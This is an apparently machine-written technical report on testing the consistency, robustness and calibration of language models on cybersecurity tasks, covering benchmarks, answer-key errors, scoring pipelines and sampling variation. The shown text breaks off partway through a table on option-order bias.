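# Measuring the robustness and confidence calibration of language models on cybersecurity tasks

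## Robustness and calibration of security answers

Security teams use language models to read threat reports, look up vulnerabilities, rate how serious a flaw is and review code. The usual measure of their performance is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Accuracy does not show how stable the answers are or which ones to trust. Robustness testing checks whether a model gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded, and calibration testing checks whether the confidence figure given with each answer is a reliable guide to whether it is right.

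Suppose an analyst gives a model a long report on an intrusion and asks which vulnerability the attackers exploited. The report mentions several by CVE number (the public identifier of a vulnerability), but the attackers used only one. The model names a CVE with 95% confidence. Before asking colleagues to patch a live system at short notice, the analyst submits the same report and question again, and the model names a different CVE, also with 95% confidence. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) warn of this situation in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, because uncertainty about which CVE to patch delays the repair and gives the attackers more time.

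At most one of the two answers is right, so the model's accuracy on the pair is at most 50%, even though its stated confidence in each answer is 95%. Because the two confidence figures are equal, they don't help the analyst choose between the answers.

### Accuracy, consistency, robustness and calibration

Consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer when given the same input again. Robustness is the degree to which an answer stays correct and unchanged when the input changes in a way that leaves the right answer the same, such as when an analyst rewords a question. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

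A model can be consistent without being accurate, and its accuracy can stay stable across runs while its individual answers change. For example, a model that always names the first CVE in the report is perfectly consistent, but it is wrong whenever the exploited CVE is not the first one. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly in each run will score about 80% every time. Yet on 32% of the questions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), one of two runs will be right and the other wrong, which the average accuracy does not show.

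A model can also be robust without being very accurate. It may answer only 30 questions in 100 correctly but keep all 30 correct through every paraphrase. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness to rewording as accuracy on the reworded questions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1, so this model would get the maximum score. However, the ratio misses changes that cancel out. If rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same and the ratio is still 1. The flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the answer differs between two versions, includes all twenty changes.

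A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. That requires discrimination, the ability of the confidence figure to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one discriminates perfectly, but its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also treats calibration and discrimination as distinct parts of predictability.

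A calibrated model can still give inconsistent answers. If a report leaves it unclear which of two CVEs the attackers used, a model might name each about half the time and state 50% confidence in whichever it names. The analyst would still get two different answers, but the 50% would correctly reflect the uncertainty, whereas the 95% in the opening case is too high.

None of this concerns deliberate attacks on the model, such as instructions an adversary hides in a document. Mezzi et al. and Rabanser et al. both exclude them, and Mezzi et al. remark that uncompromised models already cause enough security problems.

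### Why the same question can get two answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampling procedure picks one token. The model then computes new probabilities based on the text so far, including that token. An identifier such as CVE-2014-6321 usually takes several tokens, so an early pick can strongly affect the rest of the identifier. Once the model has written "2014", the probable continuations are those that fit 2014.

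Sampling temperature controls how strongly the procedure favours the most probable tokens. If z(i) is the score of token i and T the temperature, then the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. A low temperature widens the differences between the scores and a high one flattens them. At temperature 0, where the formula would divide by zero, the procedure simply takes the top token.

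Suppose only two continuations are possible, each leading to a different CVE, and their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.70 and 0.30. The table shows what happens at other temperatures.

| Temperature | Probability of the leading CVE | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 48% |

The model, its scores and its knowledge of the report are the same in all four rows. A consistency figure therefore means little without the temperature that produced it, and a perfect figure at temperature 0 may only show that the setting kept the second candidate from appearing. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, took the main answers at temperature 0, then drew five more at 0.7 to see how often the same item came back. Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output in practice, partly because of small differences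 in how computers round numbers. Mezzi and colleagues still saw some variation at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed.

A token's probability measures how likely it is to come next in the text, not how likely the answer is to be true. For example, a CVE that a report mentions only as background can be a very likely continuation of "the attackers exploited", and its probability will then be high whether or not the attackers exploited it. Testing whether these probabilities track the truth requires comparing them with known answers.

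### Security tasks and their answer keys

Consistency can be measured without an answer key by comparing a model's answers with each other, but measuring accuracy, calibration, and whether answers stay correct requires one. Errors in the key distort these results. If the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly with 100% confidence will score 90% and appear overconfident by ten percentage points. The reliability of answer keys varies considerably across security tasks.

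**Multiple-choice knowledge questions** have the firmest answer keys. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for cyber threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit. One question is which mitigation helps to stop adversaries from creating system services with a lower permission level, and the correct option is "Privileged Account Management". The key comes largely from public catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, which lists attacker groups and techniques. However, a language model drafted most of the questions, and human checkers had to remove those with several correct options and fix wrong keys. ATT&CK also changes over time, so a key can go out of date.

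*SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) includes true/false questions about new CVEs, each presented with the CVE's description. It also includes true/false questions without the description, about vulnerabilities newer than the models' training data. The right response to these is to decline, so they directly test whether a model can identify when it lacks the information.

**Fact extraction** tasks ask a model to identify items in a text. One CTIBench text describes Janicab, a Mac trojan that recorded audio, took screenshots and used a scheduled job to stay on the machine. The correct answer includes the ATT&CK codes for Audio Capture, Screen Capture and Scheduled Task. For whole reports, the answer key is usually a set of human annotations, which can omit correct items. Qian used a key that lists only the primary entities of each attack campaign, so a model loses marks for naming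 another CVE that played a real part in the incident. A model that answers "Winnti Group" where the key has "APT41" is correct if the key's source treats the two names as aliases, but a scorer that doesn't match aliases will mark it wrong. Some texts also have several valid answers. An audit in *HackerSignal* (2026), a benchmark that links security texts to CVEs, confirmed the labelled CVE in 174 of 231 cases and found that about a fifth could defensibly match more than one.

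The correct answers are even less certain in attribution, the task of naming the group behind an attack. Alam and colleagues removed the group names from 50 vendor reports and asked models to supply them. They used the vendor's own judgement as the answer key and scored responses with a middle category, "plausible", for naming a related group.

**Mapping a CVE to a CWE** means identifying the type of weakness behind a vulnerability from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of more than 900 categories. For example, CVE-2018-15506 concerns a media program whose XML parser lets attackers read files through external references, so the correct category is CWE-611, "Improper Restriction of XML External Entity Reference". The answer key normally comes from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government collection. It is fairly reliable when the description names the weakness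 outright, as in this example. In other cases, one CVE can have several CWE labels, so *Minerva* (2026), a work on training models for threat intelligence, uses the full list as the target.

In **CVSS scoring**, the model rates the severity of a vulnerability on the standard scale from 0 to 10. It chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and a fixed formula turns them into the score. A flaw scores 9.8 if anyone can easily exploit it over the network, without an account or a click from a victim, and gain full control of the affected component. If the rater decides that a victim has to click on something, the score drops to 8.8 and the label changes from "critical" to "high". Choosing the values requires judgment. Alam and colleagues point out that an accurate score needs more information than the short CVE description, and *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) notes that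 human evaluators are likely to differ from one another. A model that lands one point away from the NVD score may be no further off than a second expert would be.

**Judging code** is a yes-or-no task in its simplest form. For example, a model given a C function that copies a user's input into a 64-byte buffer without checking the length should call it vulnerable. *MiST* (2026), a paper on training models for security work, tests this with PrimeVul, a collection of labelled functions from real C and C++ programs. PrimeVul includes pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both correctly, so calling every function vulnerable gets no credit. The "vulnerable" labels are more reliable than the "not vulnerable" ones, because a function without a known flaw may still have one that nobody has found.

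A request for secure code has no single right answer. For example, a function that looks up a user by name in a database has many good versions, and many others that let an attacker insert database commands through the name. Graders therefore test whether the code works and check its security with attack tests, an automatic scanner or an expert's review. Passing the security check shows only that the code lacks the flaws that the check looks for.

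**Sorting alerts** means deciding which ones deserve attention first. If an employee's account logs in from a new country at three in the morning and downloads two gigabytes of files, an analyst has to judge whether this is an intrusion or a business trip. *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (2026) contrasts such judgements, which depend on attack patterns, the actor's intent and the observed impact together, with CVSS, which rates a single vulnerability by a standard method. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which covers the triage of threat information, uses expert annotations as the answer key. Two competent analysts can disagree about the same alert, particularly if they know different things about the organisation.

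### Missed vulnerabilities and wasted reviews

An accuracy score counts every error equally, but false alarms and misses have very different consequences. Flagging a harmless function wastes half an hour of someone's time, while a missed vulnerability stays open until someone else, possibly an attacker, finds it. In the opening case, a single wrong answer does both kinds of damage because the team rushes to patch something that wasn't urgent and leaves the exploited vulnerability unpatched.

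Mezzi and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that accepts or discards findings based on the model's confidence in them. Poor calibration makes the pipeline accept false findings when the model is overconfident, such as an attack attributed to the wrong group, and discard correct ones when it is underconfident, such as a correct CVE.

As a rough example, suppose that a review takes half an hour and always finds the vulnerability if there is one, and that a missed vulnerability takes 400 hours to clean up. Reviewing a finding then saves time on average whenever the chance that it is real exceeds 0.5/400, or one in 800. Discarding a finding at 2% confidence leads to eight hours of clean-up on average, compared with half an hour to review it. This comparison assumes that the confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that 2% of the findings reported at 2% confidence are real.

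Reviewing every finding is impractical, because 10,000 findings at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours. False alarms also take up reviewers' attention, so when there are enough of them, reviewers miss real problems.

Some mistakes cannot be undone. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba C and Nath, 2026), a survey of tools for police officers who arrive first at a cyber incident, gives the example of switching off an infected computer, which may seem safe but can erase decryption keys that exist only in memory. One confident piece of bad advice of this kind can outweigh many correct answers. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave the severity of harmful failures out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

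## Choosing questions, scoring answers and repeating runs

To find out whether rewording a question changes a model's answer, an evaluator first has to know how the model answers the original question and how much that answer varies when the same question is repeated. This baseline depends on which questions the evaluator chooses, the program that scores the answers, and how many times the evaluator submits each question. If any of these changes between the original test and the reworded one, a difference in scores may have nothing to do with the wording.

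### Five sets of security questions

CTIBench, SECURE and CyberMetric all date from 2024. CyberMetric is a set of multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from standards and research papers. The group behind CTIBench followed it with AthenaBench in 2025. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) collects practice questions for professional certificates in networking and industrial security. The sizes of the other four sets in the table come from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight security benchmarks.

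| Set | Source of the questions | Size | Answer key | Risk that models saw it in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | Standards and research papers | 10,000, including a checked subset of 500 | Human experts approved the content | High: public since 2024 |
| CTIBench | Public catalogues, CVE records, vendor reports | 4,610 in five tasks | Mostly catalogue entries | High: public since 2024 |
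| AthenaBench | CVE, CWE and ATT&CK entries, threat reports | 8,100 in six tasks | Mostly catalogue entries | Moderate: some recent CVEs, but public since 2025 |
| SECURE | ATT&CK, CWE, CVEs from 2024, government advisories | 4,068 in six tasks | Model-drafted and human-checked, or taken from the advisories | Low for models of early 2024, higher for later ones |
| CyberCertBench | Public exam-practice websites | 437 | Experts reviewed every item | High: the source pages are public |

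The last column is an inference from dates and availability, since only a search of the training data could settle the matter.

A set's headline size can overstate how many questions are available for a particular test. CTIBench has 2,500 multiple-choice questions but only 60 on extracting attack techniques and 50 on attribution. SecBench, another set in the audit, reports 47,910 questions, but its developers released only 3,000, of which 661 are in English.

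A question set's difficulty matters as much as its size, because testing calibration requires wrong answers as well as right ones. Keppler and colleagues found that leading models approach or reach perfect scores on an 80-question version of CyberMetric. In the audit, GPT-5.4 scored 96% on the 500-question version, and its 20 errors are too few to judge whether its confidence drops when it is wrong. Models get more of the certificate questions wrong. The best model Keppler and colleagues compared scored 62.4% on those about configuring Fortinet's security products.

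Keppler and colleagues also made a harder version of their set by dropping every question that at least two of three small models answered correctly. This removed 217 of the 437 questions and left only 14 in one of the four categories. Such filtering gives an evaluator more errors to study, but it favors hard questions, so a model's confidence will probably exceed its accuracy by more than it would in everyday use.

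Adding more question sets may provide less new information than expected. Berriche and colleagues found that a single factor explained 95.25% of the variation in scores across 23 tasks and ten models, meaning that a model that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. But their models ranged from 8 billion parameters to large commercial systems, and a range that wide would produce much of this pattern on almost any test. The result is therefore weak evidence about two models of similar strength, and it covers only accuracy.

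### Questions the model may have seen before

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the test questions, usually with their answers. The score then partly measures memory of those questions, and the robustness and calibration figures become less reliable. A model that has memorised a question's exact wording may get the original right and a paraphrase wrong, which makes it look fragile. If it recognises the question in any wording, it looks more robust than it would be on new questions. In both cases, its high confidence on familiar questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

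Bhusal and colleagues expect models to have been trained on the ATT&CK and CWE websites, and their 2,036 multiple-choice questions test how accurately models recall them. To test comprehension, they used CVEs published in 2024 and confirmed that the training data of all seven models they tested ended before those CVEs were published. This safeguard may not work for newer models, because a model trained on data from 2025 may have seen both the CVEs and the published questions about them.

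Keppler and colleagues don't redistribute their questions, but anyone gathering training data can still access the websites they came from. Even so, models seem unlikely to have memorised the questions wholesale, at least those on Fortinet products, where the best score was 62.4%.

An evaluator can reduce the risk of contamination by writing questions about CVEs that are newer than the model's training data and keeping them private. If accuracy is much lower on these than on older questions of the same type, contamination is one possible explanation. Another is that the training data lacks the new facts. Supplying the CVE description with every question, old or new, helps distinguish between these explanations because the model is then given the relevant facts in both cases.

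Old questions can also have wrong answer keys. Berriche and colleagues looked for questions on which at least half of the models that gave a readable answer chose the same answer, and that answer differed from the key. They found 1,140 such questions among 48,662 and had a language model check 998 of them against authoritative sources. It rated the key wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. In the rest, either the case was unclear or both the key and the models' shared answer were wrong. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 50 of these ratings and confirmed 46.

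One of the faulty questions describes an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data and asks for the total length. The answer key gives 60 bytes, but the correct length is 52. In another, the answer key follows one of two severity assessments in the National Vulnerability Database, while most models' answers matched the other.

The 238 cases are about 0.5% of all the questions, and the true share is probably higher because the method misses errors on which the models didn't agree. The suspect questions are unevenly spread, with 795 of the 1,140 in AthenaBench and none in CyberMetric. It makes sense to review such questions before measuring calibration.

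### How the scoring procedure changes the score

The same model can get very different scores on the same questions depending on the software around it. Berriche and colleagues describe a benchmark score as the output of five stages:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D)))),

where D is the set of questions, P the prompt, I the procedure that generates answers from model m, E the extraction and grading of those answers, and A the rule that combines the grades. A change at any stage can move the score while the model stays the same.

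They tested ten models in April and May 2026. Two were commercial (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and four were general models with downloadable weights (Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B). The other four were models that their developers had trained further on security material (Primus-Nemotron-70B, Primus-Merged-8B, Foundation-Sec-8B and RedSage-Qwen3-8B). Besides CyberMetric, CTIBench, AthenaBench, SECURE and SecBench, the audit covered SecEval, RedSage-Bench and the computer security questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

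For each of the eight benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues compared nine settings in the documentation with the released code. Of the 72 settings, 28 matched, 36 were undefined in the documentation, and for the other 8 the released materials contradicted the documentation or each other.

They changed one setting at a time where they could. When they changed extraction or grading, they re-scored stored answers, so the model's text was identical in both conditions. The table gives some of the largest effects.

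| Setting | Benchmark and model | One choice | The other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first line break, or let the model finish | RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | 0.0% | 85.9% |
| Allow 5 output tokens, or 16 | SecEval, GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Take the top token, or sample at temperature 1 | CyberMetric, Primus-Merged | 17.2% | 57.2% |
| Require an exact match, or only the right beginning | RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% |
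| Count unreadable answers as wrong, or leave them out | CTIBench CVE-to-CWE, Gemma-4 | 0.2% | 100.0% |
| Grade the written answer, or compare option probabilities | RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Accept only the right group, or also related groups | CTIBench attribution, Qwen3.6 | 32.0% | 62.0% |

Most of these gaps have mundane causes. The RedSage-Bench script cuts off output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the first line break comes during the reasoning, so the script cut off every answer. The service hosting GPT-5.4 doesn't accept an output limit below 16 tokens, so it rejected all 2,189 SecEval requests. The SecEval script then saved the error messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D, so the 0.3% came from chance matches.

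Prompts caused similar problems. CyberMetric's prompt specifies the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Gemma-4 copied the literal X on 404 of the 500 questions, and Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490. They scored 4.0% and 1.0% respectively, compared with 95.2% and 85.2% with a corrected prompt and standardised settings.

On one of the SECURE tasks, Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options or wrote an explanation instead of just giving a letter. The extraction program took the first option letter it found, which could be the "A" at the top of the repeated list. SECURE comes without an extraction program, so Berriche and colleagues reconstructed one.

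Gemma-4's 100% score on the CVE-to-CWE task is based on only two of its 1,000 answers, because the program could not read the rest. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would lower the score to 0.2%. AthenaBench also leaves out unreadable CVSS answers. Giving them the maximum error instead lowered the affected models' scores by a median of 55.9 points and by as much as 85.4 points.

Neither written answers nor option probabilities consistently give higher scores. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored higher when the program compared the probabilities of the options, but Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% with that method and 85.9% with written answers. The two methods can select different options, which matters for calibration. An evaluator who grades the written answer but takes the confidence from the option probabilities may pair an answer with the confidence for a different option.

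These are extreme cases. Among the affected models, changing the extraction rule shifted scores by a median of 1.3 points. Switching between a plain prompt, a prompt with examples and a prompt that asks for reasoning shifted them by a median of 7 points. The two commercial models usually followed the requested format, so extraction rules hardly affected them. Switching between top-token and sampled answers on CyberMetric changed each of their scores by only 0.2 points. Still, a faulty script can give even a strong model a very low score, as it did when GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval.

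### What happened to the rankings

Berriche and colleagues then ran all the models with the same settings: temperature 0, no stop rules and enough tokens for an answer. They used GPT-5.4 to extract each answer and compare it with the key, and counted unreadable answers as wrong. The average score on CyberMetric rose from 59.4% to 92.3%, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 95.8 points to 11. On CTIBench, the average rose only from 45.7% to 47.0%.

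All ten models except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places on at least one benchmark when the results were standardised. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on all eight benchmarks. The four security-trained models fell three to seven places on the MMLU questions, so a buyer who picked one for its original MMLU ranking might have chosen differently. The rank correlation between the original and standardised results, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for a reversed one, was −0.47 on MMLU, 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks.

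To check whether chance could explain the shifts, the researchers redrew the questions at random 5,000 times and reranked the models each time. All 35 shifts of three or more places kept their direction in at least 97.7% of the draws. The check treated the original ranking as fixed, so it leaves out some of the uncertainty. The scores are also much closer together after standardisation. On the 100 MMLU questions, all ten models scored between 74% and 90%, so a difference of a few questions can move a model several places.

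Berriche and colleagues also compared similar tasks in CTIBench and AthenaBench and found that the two benchmarks' model rankings agreed only weakly. Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.29 for CVSS scoring and 0.24 for attribution. The researchers attribute the weak agreement largely to different scoring rules. CTIBench reports the average error in the CVSS score, where lower is better, while AthenaBench converts it into a percentage, where higher is better. But reversing one scale would remove this difference in direction. The benchmarks also contain different questions, with only 50 on attribution in one and 100 in the other, so chance probably accounts for part of the disagreement.

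GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the tested models, an apparent conflict of interest that seems to have done little harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-graded the other nine models' answers on 22 of the 23 tasks and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 99.6% of those answers. GPT-5.4's score was 0.22 points higher under its own grading. Human reviewers checked 120 deliberately difficult cases and found the judge right in 113.

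The standardised scores suit some uses better than others. A lenient judge is suitable for measuring what a model knows, and none of the eight benchmarks sets out to test formatting. But if a company feeds the model's answers straight into a patching system, an answer its software can't read is a failure. Reporting the share of unreadable answers alongside the accuracy covers both uses.

Robustness tests need this separation too. If a reworded question leads the model to explain itself before answering, the program may pick up a letter from the explanation, which raises the flip rate even though the model's conclusion is the same. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing all the settings in advance and saving the raw text of every answer. With the raw text, they can also apply a better extraction rule later without querying the model again. Reading a few dozen raw answers before the full run would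 have revealed most of the failures in the table.

### Sentences, paragraphs and full reports

A test on short texts can overestimate how well a model extracts facts from real reports. Mezzi and colleagues compared their precision, the share of extracted items that are correct, with that of earlier work on extracting threat intelligence. Xuren Wang and colleagues had reported 0.89 on sentences averaging 20 words and 0.83 on another set averaging 18. Hu and colleagues had reported 0.88 on paragraphs of about 106 words. Mezzi and colleagues give 0.76 for 350 full reports, which average 3,009 words, with the longest at 21,569.

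The reports describe campaigns by 86 attacker groups between 2008 and 2020. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 to identify the group, the campaign's start date, the exploited CVEs and how the attackers got in. Newer models have since replaced all three. Even the longest report fit in each model's context window, so the researchers didn't have to cut any text.

Length probably matters because a full report contains many plausible wrong answers. It may mention other groups that used the same method, or CVEs that the same group exploited in other attacks. One report on the group APT37 describes links in targeted phishing emails but also contains a passage suggesting that the method of entry is unknown. A single sentence about the attack leaves out most of these distractions. Mezzi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that extracts everything correctly from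 one paragraph but adds wrong groups and dates when given the whole report.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, though, because the earlier studies used different models and texts and looked for different kinds of items. It is also unclear how Mezzi and colleagues arrived at 0.76. When the models were given no examples, precision ranged from 0.53 to 0.89 depending on the model and the type of item, and the plain average of the twelve figures is 0.74. Precision for group names was 0.87 to 0.89, as high as in the studies of short texts. The low figures were for CVEs (0.67 to 0.72) and methods of entry (0.53 to 0.68), for which a long report contains many candidates.

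The models may also have named groups from memory instead of working them out from the text. The campaigns were up to 16 years old when these models appeared, and Mezzi and colleagues note that the models should know them. Results on reports about new campaigns could therefore be worse.

A cleaner test would keep the model, question and correct answer the same and vary only the surrounding text. An evaluator could start with the paragraph that contains the answer, then add the neighbouring sections, and finally submit the whole report. Any drop in score would come from the added text. For a baseline, it is simpler to use inputs as long as those the model will receive in practice.

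### The same input ten times

To measure how much results vary under identical conditions, Mezzi and colleagues also submitted each input ten times at temperature 0 with the same random seed, the number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. They did this for extraction, where the model works from a report, and for generation, where it is given a group's name and a description and must supply facts such as the group's country and the CVEs it has exploited. The models had either seen examples in the prompt or been trained further on such examples, and the inputs came from the 30% of the data held back for testing.

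The ten runs gave ten scores for each type of item. The researchers then used bootstrapping: they repeatedly drew samples from the ten scores, with replacement, and averaged each sample. The 5th and 95th percentiles of those averages are the ends of the interval.

Mezzi and colleagues report that the intervals for extraction were at most 0.02 wide, but one in their results, for CVEs with the further-trained GPT-4o, runs from 0.71 to 0.74. The widest interval for generation was 0.06 (0.19 to 0.25), for the share of a group's CVEs that Gemini supplied. Many intervals had zero width.

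These intervals describe the average of ten runs, but a user normally sees only one run. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, about 90% of them fall in a range 3.3 points wide. The interval for the average of ten runs is about one point wide, narrower by a factor of √10. The published widths therefore understate how much scores vary between single runs.

### Why fixed settings still give different answers

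At temperature 0 the model makes no random choices when it picks tokens, so setting a seed doesn't remove the variation that remains, which comes partly from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, bfloat16, a compact number format common in language models, can't represent any number between 256 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258.

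A model adds up many numbers for each token, and the hardware splits this work into parts that run at the same time. The split can depend on how many other users' requests the hardware is processing at that moment, so the same input can produce slightly different scores each time.

Usually this has no visible effect, because the top token is far enough ahead. But if two tokens have probabilities of 0.5001 and 0.4999, a tiny change can reverse their order and lead to a different answer, even at temperature 0. Near-ties are most likely where a report supports two answers about equally well, so the unstable questions will often be ones an analyst would also find hard.

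A provider may also change a hosted model without changing its name, so Berriche and colleagues recorded the exact identifier and time of each run. An evaluator who runs the original questions in March and the reworded ones in May could be comparing two different models. Running both sets of questions side by side in random order avoids this.

### Changed answers behind a stable score

Mezzi and colleagues treat an interval of zero width as perfect consistency, meaning that the model gives the same output every time. But gains and losses can cancel out between runs, just as they can after rewording. Take two runs on the same 100 questions, each with a score of 80:

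| | Second run right | Second run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First run right** | 70 | 10 |
| **First run wrong** | 10 | 10 |

The model answered ten questions correctly only in the first run and another ten only in the second. At least 20% of the answers therefore changed, even though the two scores are the same and an interval based on them would have zero width. The model may also have replaced one wrong answer with another on some of the ten questions it got wrong both times, so the flip rate is between 20% and 30%. Finding the exact rate requires comparing the answers themselves.

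Gains and losses partly cancelled out in Berriche and colleagues' two CyberMetric runs of Primus-Merged, though these runs used different settings. The score rose by 40 points, or 200 of the 500 questions, but 274 answers changed between right and wrong. This means 237 answers must have changed from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong.

To measure consistency, an evaluator has to keep the answer to every question in every run. With more than two runs, a useful measure is the share of pairs of runs that disagree on a question, averaged over the questions. If a model names one CVE in eight of ten runs and another in the other two, 16 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 36%. Counting the questions on which any run differs is simpler, but that count grows with the number of runs. If a model gives an unusual answer to a question 5% of the time, its answers have about a 10% chance of differing across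 two runs and a 40% chance across ten.

When comparing answers, the evaluator should ignore differences that don't matter, such as two names for the same group or the order of the CVEs in a list. The share of answers that still differ is the background rate for the tests with altered questions. If 6% of the answers change when the evaluator repeats the question and 10% change when they reword it, rewording accounts for about four percentage points.

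### The error that comes from the choice of questions

Even a model that always gives the same answers has an uncertain score, because the test contains only some of the possible questions. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The model's accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. This range shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

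| Number of questions | Example | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | CTIBench attribution | ±11.1 points |
| 100 | MMLU computer security | ±7.8 points |
| 500 | CyberMetric, checked subset | ±3.5 points |
| 2,500 | CTIBench multiple choice | ±1.6 points |
| 30,000 | RedSage-Bench | ±0.5 points |

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Bhusal and colleagues had a language model write up to ten questions from a single web page, and a tested model that has learned the page's content well may answer most of them correctly. The real margin of error for such a set is wider than the formula gives.

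Sampling error is how much a score would change with other questions of the same kind, while run-to-run variation is how much it changes when the model is given the same questions again. Mezzi and colleagues calculated an interval for GPT-4o's score on group names with examples in the prompt, and both ends were 0.84. But 30% of 350 reports is 105, which gives a sampling margin of about ±7 points, so the zero-width interval doesn't show how the model would do on another 105 reports.

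Repeating the runs only partly reduces the margin of error. In the example with two scores of 80, 20% of the questions changed between right and wrong. This suggests that about 0.10 of the total variance of 0.16 per question comes from the model's inconsistency and the other 0.06 from differences between the questions. Averaging ten runs reduces the variance from inconsistency to 0.01 and the margin from ±7.8 to ±5.2 points. Reducing the margin below ±4.8 points requires more questions, however many runs are averaged.

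Comparisons on the same questions can be more precise than these margins suggest. Suppose accuracy on 100 questions falls from 80% to 75% after rewording. If five answers went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If 15 went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time, so the fall could easily be chance, even though at least 25 answers changed.

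## Rewording questions and altering reports

Once an evaluator knows how much a model's answers vary on identical input, they can alter the input and count how many more answers change. A deliberate alteration is called a perturbation, and it tests robustness only if the right answer stays the same. If a paraphrase changes the right answer, a scorer using the old key will mark a model wrong for giving the new, correct one.

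### Six alterations and how to check them

All the alterations in the table imitate ordinary working conditions. Analysts word the same question differently and type in a hurry. A pasted report may include pages about other incidents, vendors contradict each other, and people who report a bug tend to stress how severe it is.

| Alteration | Example | How the right answer could change | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
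| Option order | The correct option moves from B to D | An option refers to others, such as "all of the above" | Search for such options and leave those questions out |
| Paraphrase | "Which flaw did the attackers use?" becomes "How did they break in?" | "How" could also mean phishing or a stolen password | Experts answer the new version without seeing the key |
| Typing errors | "vulnerabilty" | The error lands in a CVE number, an address or the word "not" | Protect these strings automatically |
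| Irrelevant text | A paragraph about another group's campaign | The paragraph contains a second correct answer | Search it for items of the type the question asks for |
| Conflicting statement | "Another vendor names a different CVE" | The new claim has as much support as the old one | Decide beforehand what evidence settles the matter |
| Narrative tone | "A flaw" becomes "a devastating flaw" | Emphasis turns into a new factual claim | List the relevant facts in both versions and compare |

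Even shuffling the answer options can break a question, so shuffled questions need to be checked. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found 78 questions with options such as "all of the above" in a sample of 1,140 from MMLU, the general knowledge test. Such an option was the right answer in 41 of the 78, and it came last in 37 of those 41. If a shuffle moves "all of the above" to the top, it no longer refers to the other options.

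Software can partly check a paraphrase by extracting every CVE number, version number, address and file hash from both versions and comparing the lists. Matching lists don't show that the meaning is unchanged, so someone who knows the field should also answer the paraphrased question without seeing the original or the answer key. A reviewer who knows the expected answer is more likely to read it into an unclear sentence. If two reviewers independently give the original answer, the paraphrase is probably sound.

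Reviewers can check every question in a set of 200, but should check a random sample of a larger set. If none of 60 sampled paraphrases changes the correct answer, the share that do in the full set could still be as high as about 5% (3/60, at 95% confidence). That matters if the effect under study is only a few percentage points. The evaluator should also ask the reviewers to answer the original questions, because if an original has no clear answer, they can't tell whether an alteration preserved it.

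### Option order

Early tests of option order used general benchmarks. Hanna and Feng cite Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found that language models were unreliable at selecting options, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024), who found that performance changed substantially when they reordered the options.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on newer models. Each model answered about 14,000 MMLU questions four times, with the correct answer always at A in one run, B in another, then C, then D. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's scores at its best and worst positions, with the models' separate reasoning modes turned off.

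| Model | Direct answer | With five examples | Asked to reason first | Reasoning and examples |
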